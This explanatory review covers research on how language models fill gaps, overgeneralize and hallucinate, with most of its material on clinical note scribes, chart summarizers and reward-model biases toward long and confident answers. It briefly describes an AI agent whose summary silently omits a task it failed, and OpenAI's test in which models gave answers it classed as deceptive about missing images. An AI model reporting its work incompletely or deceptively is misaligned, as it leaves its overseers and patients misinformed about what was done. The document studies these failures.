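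The same thing happens in real summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. They tested the newest of these models in March 2025, so the rates are now history. They called a conclusion generalized if it did any of three things: describe a result as true of a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put it in the present tense, or recommend an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. These are the numbers for the summaries of the same abstracts:

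| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also asked for no inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

After subtracting the 20 abstracts that were already general, Peters and Chin-Yee found overgeneralization rates of 26% to 73% for the last three models across the prompts tested. Claude models had the lowest rates. For full articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

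Their definition is broad. Many careful writers report findings in the present tense, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. Still, a doctor who reads that a drug helps patients can't tell from the summary that it helped some of the patients in one trial.

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in three of these four models, while Mohammadi's sentence worked very well on a different task. One likely reason is that Mohammadi's sentence described the desired behaviour, including what to do when the material ran out. A request to avoid inaccuracies doesn't specify that dropping "most" is an inaccuracy. This is a guess, because neither paper compares the two instructions on the same texts. If the guess is right, an instruction for the cough call should be equally specific, for example: "If the nurse advised a test, write 'advised', and do not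 write that it took place."

### When the record is wrong

An instruction to stay within the record offers little protection if the record contains an error. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, showed this with three small open models and 1,000 factual questions. In this setup, software searches a document collection and gives the model five passages to answer from. In the "missing" condition, the passages were on the right topic but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong one and put that passage among four without an answer. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the altered passage names Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn. Only 532 of the questions allowed a clean swap.

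When the prompt told the models to abstain if the passages weren't sufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions when the answer was missing. With the same prompt, they answered 41.6% when the passages were misleading. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. The table compares this prompt with the other methods Setiawan tried. The last column shows how often the models still answered when all the passages were good.

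| Method | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, good passages |
|---|---|---|
| Told to use only the passages | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Also told to abstain if they are insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Also told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with the model's own memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the model's memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

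Asking for reasoning barely helped. The two checks against the model's memory caught far more of the planted errors, but they also rejected many correct answers. Their accuracy depends on that memory, and without any passages these models answered only 12% of the altered questions correctly. A model's general knowledge would be even less useful for catching errors in a telephone call, because it doesn't include what this caller takes.

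A summary that repeated the planted name would be faithful to the record but false, like the note that the patient takes Prozac. An instruction to stay within the record can't prevent this error and may even encourage it. To catch it, someone needs a second source, such as the patient's chart or a call back. However, about a third of the answers to misleading passages were neither the planted name nor the right one, so a passage that looks relevant may prompt a model to guess even when the model doesn't copy from it.

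Setiawan's results also help explain Mohammadi's. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B. The model filled 90% of the gaps in Mohammadi's pilot without the extra sentence, but answered fewer than 4% of the questions with missing answers under Setiawan's most basic prompt. That prompt already told the model to use only the passages, and the model's response form offered "abstain" as one of two decisions. The questions also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that giving a model a place to record "unknown" matters a good deal. A note template could do the same by allowing "not discussed" under every heading.

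### When the question or the image is incomplete

Gaps can also occur in what the user asks. *Wrong with Confidence* tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once without the name or other detail that identified the subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" A sensible reply is to ask which chief. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and attempted the rest.

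Of the 471 attempted answers to incomplete questions, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Just 27 (5.7%) stated an assumption about who or what the question meant, or noted that something was missing. The researchers found these by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed a few. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged caveats. Only 27.3% of wrong answers to incomplete questions carried a hedge, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete ones.

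A summarizer can make the same kind of silent assumption. If the caller in the cough call had said "my husband's on it too, and he gets this", the summarizer would have to decide whether "it" means lisinopril and whether "this" means the cough. If it didn't mark those decisions, readers couldn't tell the summary from one based on a clear statement.

The GPT-5 system card, a 2025 OpenAI document on the model's safety tests, describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from a set of questions about charts. Its earlier model o3 gave answers that OpenAI classified as deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI had trained the new model on tasks with some important input removed, such as a question about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The test closely resembled this training, so it is hard to tell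 from the result how far the improvement extends beyond similar tasks.

Later evidence suggests that it may not extend very far. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories, from medicine to everyday scenes, without supplying the images. They counted how often a model described what it "saw" without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions typical of benchmark tests, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time. The questions, the scoring and possibly the model settings differed from OpenAI's, so the 9% and the 60% don't contradict each other, but they show how much a measured rate can depend on how the question is asked.

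Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but results naming a disease outnumbered both combined, and the diseases included melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. The MedCalc-Bench rule in the previous section makes patients look too healthy by filling gaps with "normal", but a model that never received the caller's X-ray could just as well make the caller look too ill.

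These were leading models when the researchers tested them, but all three companies have since released newer ones, so the rates may be out of date. The failure persists, though. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take both images and text. The researchers withheld one of the two inputs, had the model predict whether the missing input would change the answer, and then restored it. On some tasks, restoring the input changed the answer for a median of 70.1% of examples, but the models rarely predicted this. When a model did label its input insufficient, it was often right.

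So a model's warning about a gap is worth taking seriously, but the lack of a warning is only weak evidence that nothing important is missing. In the terms of the previous section, $d$ is low for these warnings. For example, say a summary has a 50% chance of containing a gap that matters. If the model flags only 10% of such gaps and never raises a false alarm, that chance is still 47% after the reader finds no warning.

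### How good the guesses are

Models' guesses can look surprisingly accurate on standard tests. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks of visual understanding, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark.

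The model had no X-ray to read, so it must have relied on something else. Asadi and colleagues point to clues in the wording, common medical knowledge, and patterns in how people write such tests. A real consultation contains some of these clues, since a patient's age and symptoms make certain findings more likely, but it lacks the patterns that come from test writing. Even when the models answered correctly, they supported the answer with details of an image that didn't exist.

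GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they simply left the image out. They suggest that an explicit request to guess makes the model more conservative. If this effect is common, a model that acknowledges a gap may make a worse guess about what is missing, although the reader at least knows that it is a guess.

Filling gaps in a text is closer to what a summarizer does. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, took 3,823 passages from Wikipedia, news articles, short everyday stories and stories that accompany photographs. They removed one to three consecutive sentences at a time, creating 9,142 gaps, and had 20 open models write the missing text. GPT-4.1-mini then rated each attempt from 1 to 5 on fluency, faithfulness to the surrounding text, connection to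 the sentences on both sides, consistency with the story, and informativeness. With moderately detailed instructions, the average was 3.80. The highest average for any model was 4.02, from Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest.

The judge saw the passage with its gap and the model's attempt, but not the missing sentences. Its ratings therefore measure how well an attempt fits the passage, and a false attempt can get top ratings. In one story, Erin loves playing football with friends and then stops. In the original, this is because the friends played too roughly and often hurt Erin by tackling. A model wrote that Erin had suffered a serious injury during a game and couldn't continue, and the attempt got 5 out of 5 on every scale.

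That hardly matters in a made-up story, but it matters more in a Wikipedia article about Chester, an Arkansas town with 35 households at the 2000 census. The missing sentence stated that 14.3% of households consisted of one person, and that 2.9% were people aged 65 or over living alone. The model wrote 28.6% and 11.4%, and again got full marks on all five scales, including faithfulness. The rest of the passage shows that the first figure is impossible. It states that 25.7% of the households, or nine, were not families. The US census counts everyone who lives alone as a non-family household, so at most nine households could have consisted of one person, but 28.6% would mean ten.

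Some gaps are much easier to fill. In another story, Chris washes a cast-iron pan with soap, and later looks for an apology and gets none. In the missing sentence, Joe freaks out at him for ruining the pan's seasoning. A model wrote that Joe scolded Chris for using soap, which can ruin the seasoning. Anyone who knows about cast-iron pans could have inferred roughly this from the surrounding sentences, but the passage about Chester gives no basis for inferring the number of people living alone. This distinction between an inference and an unrecorded detail is probably a better guide to whether a guess will be right than how fluent the guess sounds. In the cough call, high blood pressure can be inferred from the context, but the dose of lisinopril can't.

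Longer passages led to fewer bad attempts. Up to 16% of attempts at some gaps in five-sentence stories were rated below 2, compared with less than 2% in passages of 20 sentences or more. The cough call is a very short record, and its largest gap comes at the end, where no later sentence can limit what might have happened.

### Guessing events in real lives

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, compared models' guesses with what had been removed. Drawing on Hartman's critical fabulation, they tested whether models could help historians imagine events that archives left out. They chose 156 people who appear in a large collection of Black writing but rarely or never in the training data of OLMo-2, one of the model families they tested. For each person, they used OpenAI's o3 to build a timeline from the documents, typically with about six one-sentence events. They then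 hid one event and gave a model the rest of the timeline, the hidden event's date range and, in some runs, its type.

GPT-5-chat did best, with 59.7% of its guesses counted as correct when it was given the event type and the most favourable of seven prompts. Most models stayed below 50%. On average, the models did best on a person's roles, such as a job or position (44.8%), and worst on thoughts and opinions (24.9%). They also did better on events at the start of a timeline (45%) than at the end (34%).

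The models tended to get the same events wrong. At least ten of them were wrong on 59.1% of the events, and all of them were right on only 2.2%. Accepting an answer that several models share would therefore not be a safe way to fill a gap, because they might agree on an answer that is plausible but wrong.

Even the best score would be poor for a clinical note. A summarizer that filled ten gaps with 60% accuracy would add about four false statements, and nothing in the wording would show which four. The same score might be useful to a historian who wants several possibilities to look into. Sui and colleagues have this use in mind and want people to treat the results as candidates, not facts.

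### Why a similar guess may still be false

The 59.7% is not really a rate of true guesses. Sui and colleagues used a program that converts a sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Sentences with related content get similar lists. If $u$ is the list for the guess and $v$ the list for the hidden event, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

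The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for the lists' overall size. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. A guess counted as correct if it scored at least 0.73.

Suppose the hidden event is "In 1931 she became head of a school in Atlanta", and the guess is "In 1931 she became a teacher at a school in Savannah". The guess has the wrong job and the wrong city, but it might well pass because the sentences are so similar. Sui and colleagues chose an embedding program that gives more weight to the storyline than to the topic. This makes sense for comparing stories, but it probably makes a guess with a wrong name or place more likely to pass. Small changes can matter even more in medicine. "The nurse advised a chest X-ray" and "The nurse advised against a chest X-ray" differ by one word, and "10 mg" and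 "20 mg" differ by one digit.

The test can also mark a true guess wrong. The person may have taught in Savannah that year, even if the hidden event was something else. Three specialists in African American studies checked 30 of the timelines and judged 98.3% of the events accurate, but only two thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events. A correct guess about one of the missing events would be marked wrong.

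A history student marked guesses as similar to or different from the hidden events, and Sui and colleagues chose the threshold that best reproduced these labels. It matched them fairly well, scoring 0.805 out of 1 on a measure that balances both kinds of error, though the score may be slightly too high because they used the same labels to choose the threshold. The student also judged similarity, so good agreement doesn't show that the guesses were true.

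Hossain and colleagues also used five automatic measures to compare the models' attempts with the missing sentences. None had a correlation above 0.141 with any of the judge's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. How well a sentence fit its surroundings was therefore a poor guide to how closely it resembled the original, and a close resemblance doesn't reliably show that a sentence is true.

A stricter test would split each guess into separate claims and check every name, number, date and negation against the hidden text. For clinical notes, researchers could take complete recordings of calls, cut off the last few minutes, and have a model summarize what is left. If the summary of a shortened call included "no known allergies", they could check the full recording to see whether the caller ever said so.

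## What goes wrong in summaries that people already use?

Unlike experiments with planted gaps, audits check finished summaries for errors of any kind. They find invented details in many notes, but human reviewers usually report missing information more often.

### Three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified error in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). No real patients were involved. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians saw actors, another 45 were simulated American appointments, and the team wrote the other 40. Two scribes were given audio and the third a transcript. A panel of AI models checked each note against the transcript. The researchers work for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and did not name the three products.

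The British recordings had the highest share of notes with errors, at 43.4%. The share was only 18.3% for the team's own scripts that contained deliberate traps, so the traps didn't inflate the result.

The panel upheld 618 findings, many of which describe the same mistake. The team estimates that they amount to about 265 distinct errors. The findings divide as follows:

| Type of error | Findings | Share |
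|---|---|---|
| Wrong content, such as an incorrect dose | 207 | 33.5% |
| Added content | 181 | 29.3% |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% |
| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% |

The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. One clinician told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave the dose as 500 mg, half the stated maximum. Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

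Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. These account for 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors, from ten consultations whose transcripts show that no examination took place. Typically, the scribe recorded something the patient had said as something the clinician had observed. Fox and colleagues can't say how common this is, because they had no reliable list of the other telephone consultations. "Chest clear on examination" in the cough call would be a worse case of the same error, since the caller said nothing about their chest that a scribe could have misread.

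One error didn't fit any category in the published lists that the team used. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the thumb splint as fitted. As with "chest X-ray performed" in the cough call, a simple search of the transcript would find a mention of the splint. These findings all come from a single consultation, so they show only that the error can happen.

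### Why the rate falls to 24.8%

The scribes received the consultations without any patient records. In a hospital, the software would often have the patient's name, sex and appointment date. Here, when a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes sometimes filled it in. One note described a man who gave his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". When another patient said the pain "started yesterday", the note gave a calendar date, which the scribe had worked out from the day the researchers ran the recording.

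Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without the 93 findings about invented identities and the 44 about dates of this kind, keeping all 565 notes in the total. Of the 177 notes with errors, 37 had only these kinds of errors. The other 140 make up 24.8% of all notes. Removing only the identity findings gives a rate of 27.3%.

The 24.8% figure assumes that patient records would have prevented all of these errors and no others, so a scribe connected to records could make errors in more or fewer of its notes. A list of the patient's medicines might also have prevented the nifedipine error. But records can be wrong or out of date, and the census didn't test what a scribe does when the record and the conversation disagree. A record also wouldn't help with an inaudible answer to a new question. The more general problem is that the scribes filled some blanks with specific details when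 they could have flagged them, and a hospital recording will have other blanks.

### How strict the checker is

The 31.3% also depends on the panel's instructions, which told its models to reject a possible error if they could defensibly dispute it. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and gave one of the models a more lenient instruction to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of possible errors that the model upheld rose from 9.3% under the strict instruction to 79.0% under the lenient one, and the share of notes with at least one upheld error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. A second model, from another company, flagged 54.8% of the notes under the strict instruction.

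Clinicians seem closer to the lenient standard. Two of them reviewed a total of 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw altogether, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown. It still seems likely that an ordinary reviewer would find errors in more than a third of these notes.

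The strict instruction affects the mix of error types as well as the total. The panel upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. A model can check whether "nifedipine" appears in a transcript, but it has to judge whether a missing detail belonged in the note. The panel also rejected some omissions because the detail appeared elsewhere in the note, possibly under a heading where no doctor would look for it. The lowest rate, 4.5%, was for plans or possibilities written as done or definite, as in "chest X-ray performed". So the census probably undercounts omissions and these overstatements compared with fabrications.

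*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports three audits by human reviewers in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The audits covered different products and consultations, so the reviewers' standards explain only part of the difference.

### Tools that summarize a patient's chart

Other hospital software summarizes notes that clinicians have already written. Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one such tool, IP Insights from the electronic health record company Epic, at Mount Sinai, a seven-hospital health system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool produced 706 summaries covering 445 patient encounters. An AI detector split 671 of these summaries into 40,452 small claims and flagged 11.79% of the claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

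The researchers had developed the detector on 30 other summaries and tested it on five more, where physicians agreed with it on 286 of 295 claims. If it did equally well elsewhere, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, or nearer 15% if they were all missed hallucinations. Five summaries are too few to rule out a larger error. Yesil Science calls the flagged claims "fabricated", but a single rate doesn't show how many were invented outright and how many distorted something in the chart.

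The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, and Fox and colleagues cite research that found 54% to 78% duplication between successive notes. A summary could therefore leave out most of the notes and still include most of the facts, so when Yesil Science describes the tool as ignoring more than 94% of the record, that figure shouldn't be read as the share of facts omitted. The summary could still easily miss an allergy recorded only once, years ago.

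The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs of its summaries, each pair made from the same material, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors who open the same patient's chart may therefore read different summaries, with no sign of which details the other's left out.

A ten-week trial at Stanford found far fewer invented details. Grolleau and colleagues ran it in a hospital unit with 11 attending physicians, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Their system used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of each patient's stay from the admission notes and daily progress notes. Every night it emailed the physicians a new draft, which they could use, edit or ignore. It wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text for 219 of the patients (57%).

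The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They thought that 88 could have done no harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. They reported no potential for severe harm.

The physicians commented mostly on summaries they had found useful. They gave feedback on 88 of the 219 summaries they used, but on only 12 of the 165 they didn't use, and they may have ignored some of those 165 because of errors. The way they checked could also explain why they found so few inventions. A physician who has just treated a patient will notice that a summary leaves out a major event, but an invented detail that fits the rest of the story is harder to notice without going back to the notes, which a busy physician may not do. The system may also have invented less than Epic's. The two studies used different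 software and different methods, so we can't tell from comparing them which explanation is right.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found a similar pattern in 147 written comments from ten physicians about another tool built into a hospital's record system. The comments were mostly positive, but when physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One hallucination was a case of strengthening, in which the summary called the narrowing of a patient's heart valve "severe" although the chart described it as "moderate". That could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, so error counts alone don't show which type of error does more harm.

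### Rates per sentence, per note and per error

Some published error rates are much lower. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 1.47%. The study, often called CREOLA after the software its reviewers used, tested 18 ways of generating notes on 25 mock consultations each, rather than a product in use. Fifty doctors took part in checking the resulting 450 notes. Two clinicians compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements.

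The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences. They also found that the notes omitted clinically relevant content from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%). They classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions were major.

A rate of 1.47% per sentence sounds far better than errors in 31.3% of notes, but the two could describe equally good scribes. The notes had about 29 sentences each. If each sentence has the same chance $r$ of containing a hallucination, and errors occur independently, the share of notes of $n$ sentences with at least one is

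$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With $r=0.0147$ and $n=29$, this comes to 35%. Errors probably don't occur independently, because a scribe that mistakes a patient's sex may repeat the mistake throughout the note. The 191 sentences could be spread across 42% of the notes, if each were in a different note, or fit in as few as seven. Converting the rate per sentence into a rate per note therefore requires the original data.

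Asgari and colleagues also used different denominators for their two rates. They measured hallucinations as a share of the sentences in the notes and omissions as a share of the sentences in the transcripts, because omitted sentences appear only in the transcripts. The omission rate is about 2.3 times the hallucination rate, but the reviewers counted nine times as many omissions. Among major errors, there were about 3.4 times as many omissions as hallucinations. All three comparisons are correct, so a company could report whichever one suited it.

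Omissions can also make up a larger share of a scribe's errors when the scribe leaves out no more than before. Suppose its notes contain ten omissions and ten inventions, and an update removes eight of the inventions. Omissions then rise from 50% to 83% of the errors.

Here are the main results with what each one counts:

| Study | Percentage of what | Invented | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Verified findings | 29.3% (added content) | 23.1% |
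| Mount Sinai study | Small claims in the summaries | 11.79% (all hallucinations) | — |
| Stanford trial | Summaries with feedback | 2% | 25% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Sentences in the notes (invented) or transcripts (left out) | 1.47% | 3.45% |

Even when studies use the same unit, their error rates can differ for reasons unrelated to quality. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries and omissions in 47%, compared with 2% and 25% at Stanford. GPT-4 is much older than the model used at Stanford, but that may not explain the whole difference. Some of its hallucinations concerned information that had been redacted from the original notes, so the redactions may have produced part of the 42%.

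Fox and colleagues found one earlier audit they could compare directly with their own census. Physicians in the earlier audit reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%, while the census found omissions in 15.4% of its notes. The agreement is encouraging, but it could be a coincidence because the two audits used very different methods.

Pooling results can also hide large differences. Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% hallucination rate is an average over 18 experiments with good and bad designs, but a hospital would use only one design. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. An earlier version without that step had produced nine, four of them major. After the researchers changed the earlier version's prompt, major hallucinations fell from four to one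 and major omissions from 24 to ten. The new prompt included a more detailed style guide and told the model to give a problem's status as "unknown" if the transcript didn't mention it. Because the prompt changed in several ways at once, it's impossible to tell which change helped.

### Agents that report on their own work

An AI agent, a program that works on its own, usually finishes a task by summarizing what it did. That summary could leave out an obstacle that blocked part of the work, such as a missing file.

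Suppose a clinic asks an agent to summarize the day's 30 calls and list any that need a doctor's attention, but the file for one call, about a cough, is missing. The agent summarizes the other 29 and reports two urgent cases. Every sentence in its report could be true, yet the clinic would reasonably assume that the report covered all 30 calls, and nobody would phone the caller about the cough.

This is an omission and not just an unrecorded detail, because the agent tried to open the file and failed. If the software logs the agent's actions, somebody can find the failure by comparing the summary with the log. That makes these omissions easier to audit than those in a summary of a telephone call, where the recording may be the only evidence. But a user who has to read the log to find out what the agent left out gains little from the summary.

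### What a checker cannot see

An auditor who has only a transcript can't tell what happened outside it. Suppose the nurse told the caller to ring back if they became short of breath, but the recording of the cough call had already stopped. The auditor would count a hallucination against a scribe that guessed this and put it in the note, although it's true, and would give full marks to a scribe that left it out, although the doctor would lack important information. These scores are fair measures of faithfulness, but they don't measure how well the note describes the call.

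Sound recordings also leave out whatever people do without speaking. Fox and colleagues cite a study of simulated medication histories in which scribes with video made almost none of the omission errors that scribes with only audio made. Auditing an audio-only note against a transcript of the same audio can't reveal details that were visible but never spoken, because both lack them.

The physicians at Stanford had treated the patients, so they could notice events that the notes didn't mention, but they had to rely partly on memory. Clinicians also often disagree about what counts as an error, even when they have all the evidence. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged in notes were real, and their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

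Many audits also can't show whether a scribe does worse than a doctor, because they include no notes by doctors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that a comparison of 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note for the British consultations and 7.1 for the American ones. Some of these may not be mistakes, since a clinician can write down what they saw as well as what somebody said.

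Studies that do include human notes suggest that AI invents more than people do. Fox and colleagues cite an AI company's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its own product's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same appointments. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 100 hospital admissions led by NYU Langone Health. Residents edited AI-drafted summaries less than physician-written ones, and the senior physicians who then reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. The residents may have trusted the polished drafts too much, which an audit of the drafts alone would miss.

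The census didn't measure how many of the errors it counted a doctor would have corrected before signing. Researchers could test this by filming scripted consultations, giving a scribe only the sound, and asking doctors who took part to edit and sign the notes. Comparing the signed notes with the film would show which errors remain, including omissions of things nobody said aloud.

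## Does training reward answers that are long, confident and complete?

Models may fill gaps partly because training rewards it. Late in training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the scores favour length, confidence or completeness, a summary that mentions a gap may score lower than one that doesn't. The evidence is strongest for confidence and completeness, and mixed for length because several newer reward models score long answers lower. None of these experiments involved summaries of incomplete records, so applying their results to the cough call is an inference.

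### From comparisons to training

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to score the one people preferred above the other. The pairs show which answer people chose, but not why. Suppose raters compare summaries of complete consultations, and the accurate summaries also tend to be the full ones. A reward model that scores fullness will predict the raters' choices almost as well as one that scores accuracy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, however many comparisons there are.

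The developer then uses the reward model to train another model. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt and the reward model scores each one. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the model writes four summaries of the cough call, and the one with an invented dose scores highest. Training will make summaries like it more likely, even though nobody asked the model to invent doses.

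Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, which discourages repetitive or garbled text that happens to score well. If training reached its ideal end point, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ would be

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. Say the original model is equally likely to write a marked summary of the call and one with invented details, and the invented one scores 0.2 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds in favour of the invented summary go from even to about 7 to 1.

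### Length

Early reward models had a strong bias towards long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small Llama model on three sets of comparisons: human ratings of answers to open questions, upvotes on technical questions, and machine-generated preferences about dialogues. The model's answers got longer in all three cases, going from an average of 100 tokens to 230 on the human-rated set.

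To find out how much of the improvement came from length, they compared answers of similar length before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on the human-rated set, compared with 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical questions, where answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

They then threw out the reward model altogether and rewarded the model only for getting close to a target length $L$:

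$$R=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}}{L}-1\right|$$

On the human-rated set, AI judges preferred answers from the model trained with the length formula to the original model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. On the dialogues, the length formula did slightly better, at 64% against 63%.

The judges' own liking for long answers may explain part of this, but not all of it. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the text was even longer, yet the judges preferred it only 48% of the time on the human-rated set and 52% on the dialogues. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model kept the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive. This is worrying for summaries, because a short recording contains only so much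 to describe.

Raters prefer longer answers only slightly. In the test data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the preferred answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. But a reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. On Singhal's human-rated set, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. After the researchers balanced the data so that length no longer predicted the raters' choices, a new reward model picked the preferred answer 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

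Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some seem to have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length (roughly 170 words), and a long-winded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model with no length bias would choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer was short or long.

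| Reward model | Chose the shorter correct answer | Chose the long-winded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model performed at chance until the correct answer became much longer than the wrong one. The four newer models' accuracy fell by 8 to 25 percentage points when the correct answer got longer. A grader could reasonably mark down a 480-word answer to a school arithmetic problem for its length, but should still prefer it to a wrong answer.

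It isn't clear how either bias would affect summaries of the cough call. The marked summary has 53 words, the one with invented details has 29 and the silent one has 15. On length alone, the older bias would favour the marked summary and the newer one would favour the silent summary. Neither would favour the summary with invented details, unless longer answers are usually longer because they add facts, as may have been the case in Singhal's experiment.

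### Confidence

The results on hedging are more consistent. Fein and colleagues took questions from four sets and gave the reward models each answer in two forms, such as "The answer is 12" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank the four possibilities like this:

$$r(C)\ \ge\ r(C+U)\ \ge\ r(I+U)\ \ge\ r(I)$$

Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $+U$ means that the answer expresses uncertainty. Any correct answer should score higher than any incorrect one. Expressing uncertainty should lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one.

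All five reward models broke this ranking by scoring wrong answers higher overall when they were direct than when they were hedged. The only exception on a single question set was AllenAI's model, which favoured the hedged version of the wrong answer 62.6% of the time on questions with especially plausible wrong answers. The reward models also chose the correct answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points, when it was hedged and the wrong answer wasn't. The table's middle column is a simple average over the four question sets.

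| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 27.1 points |

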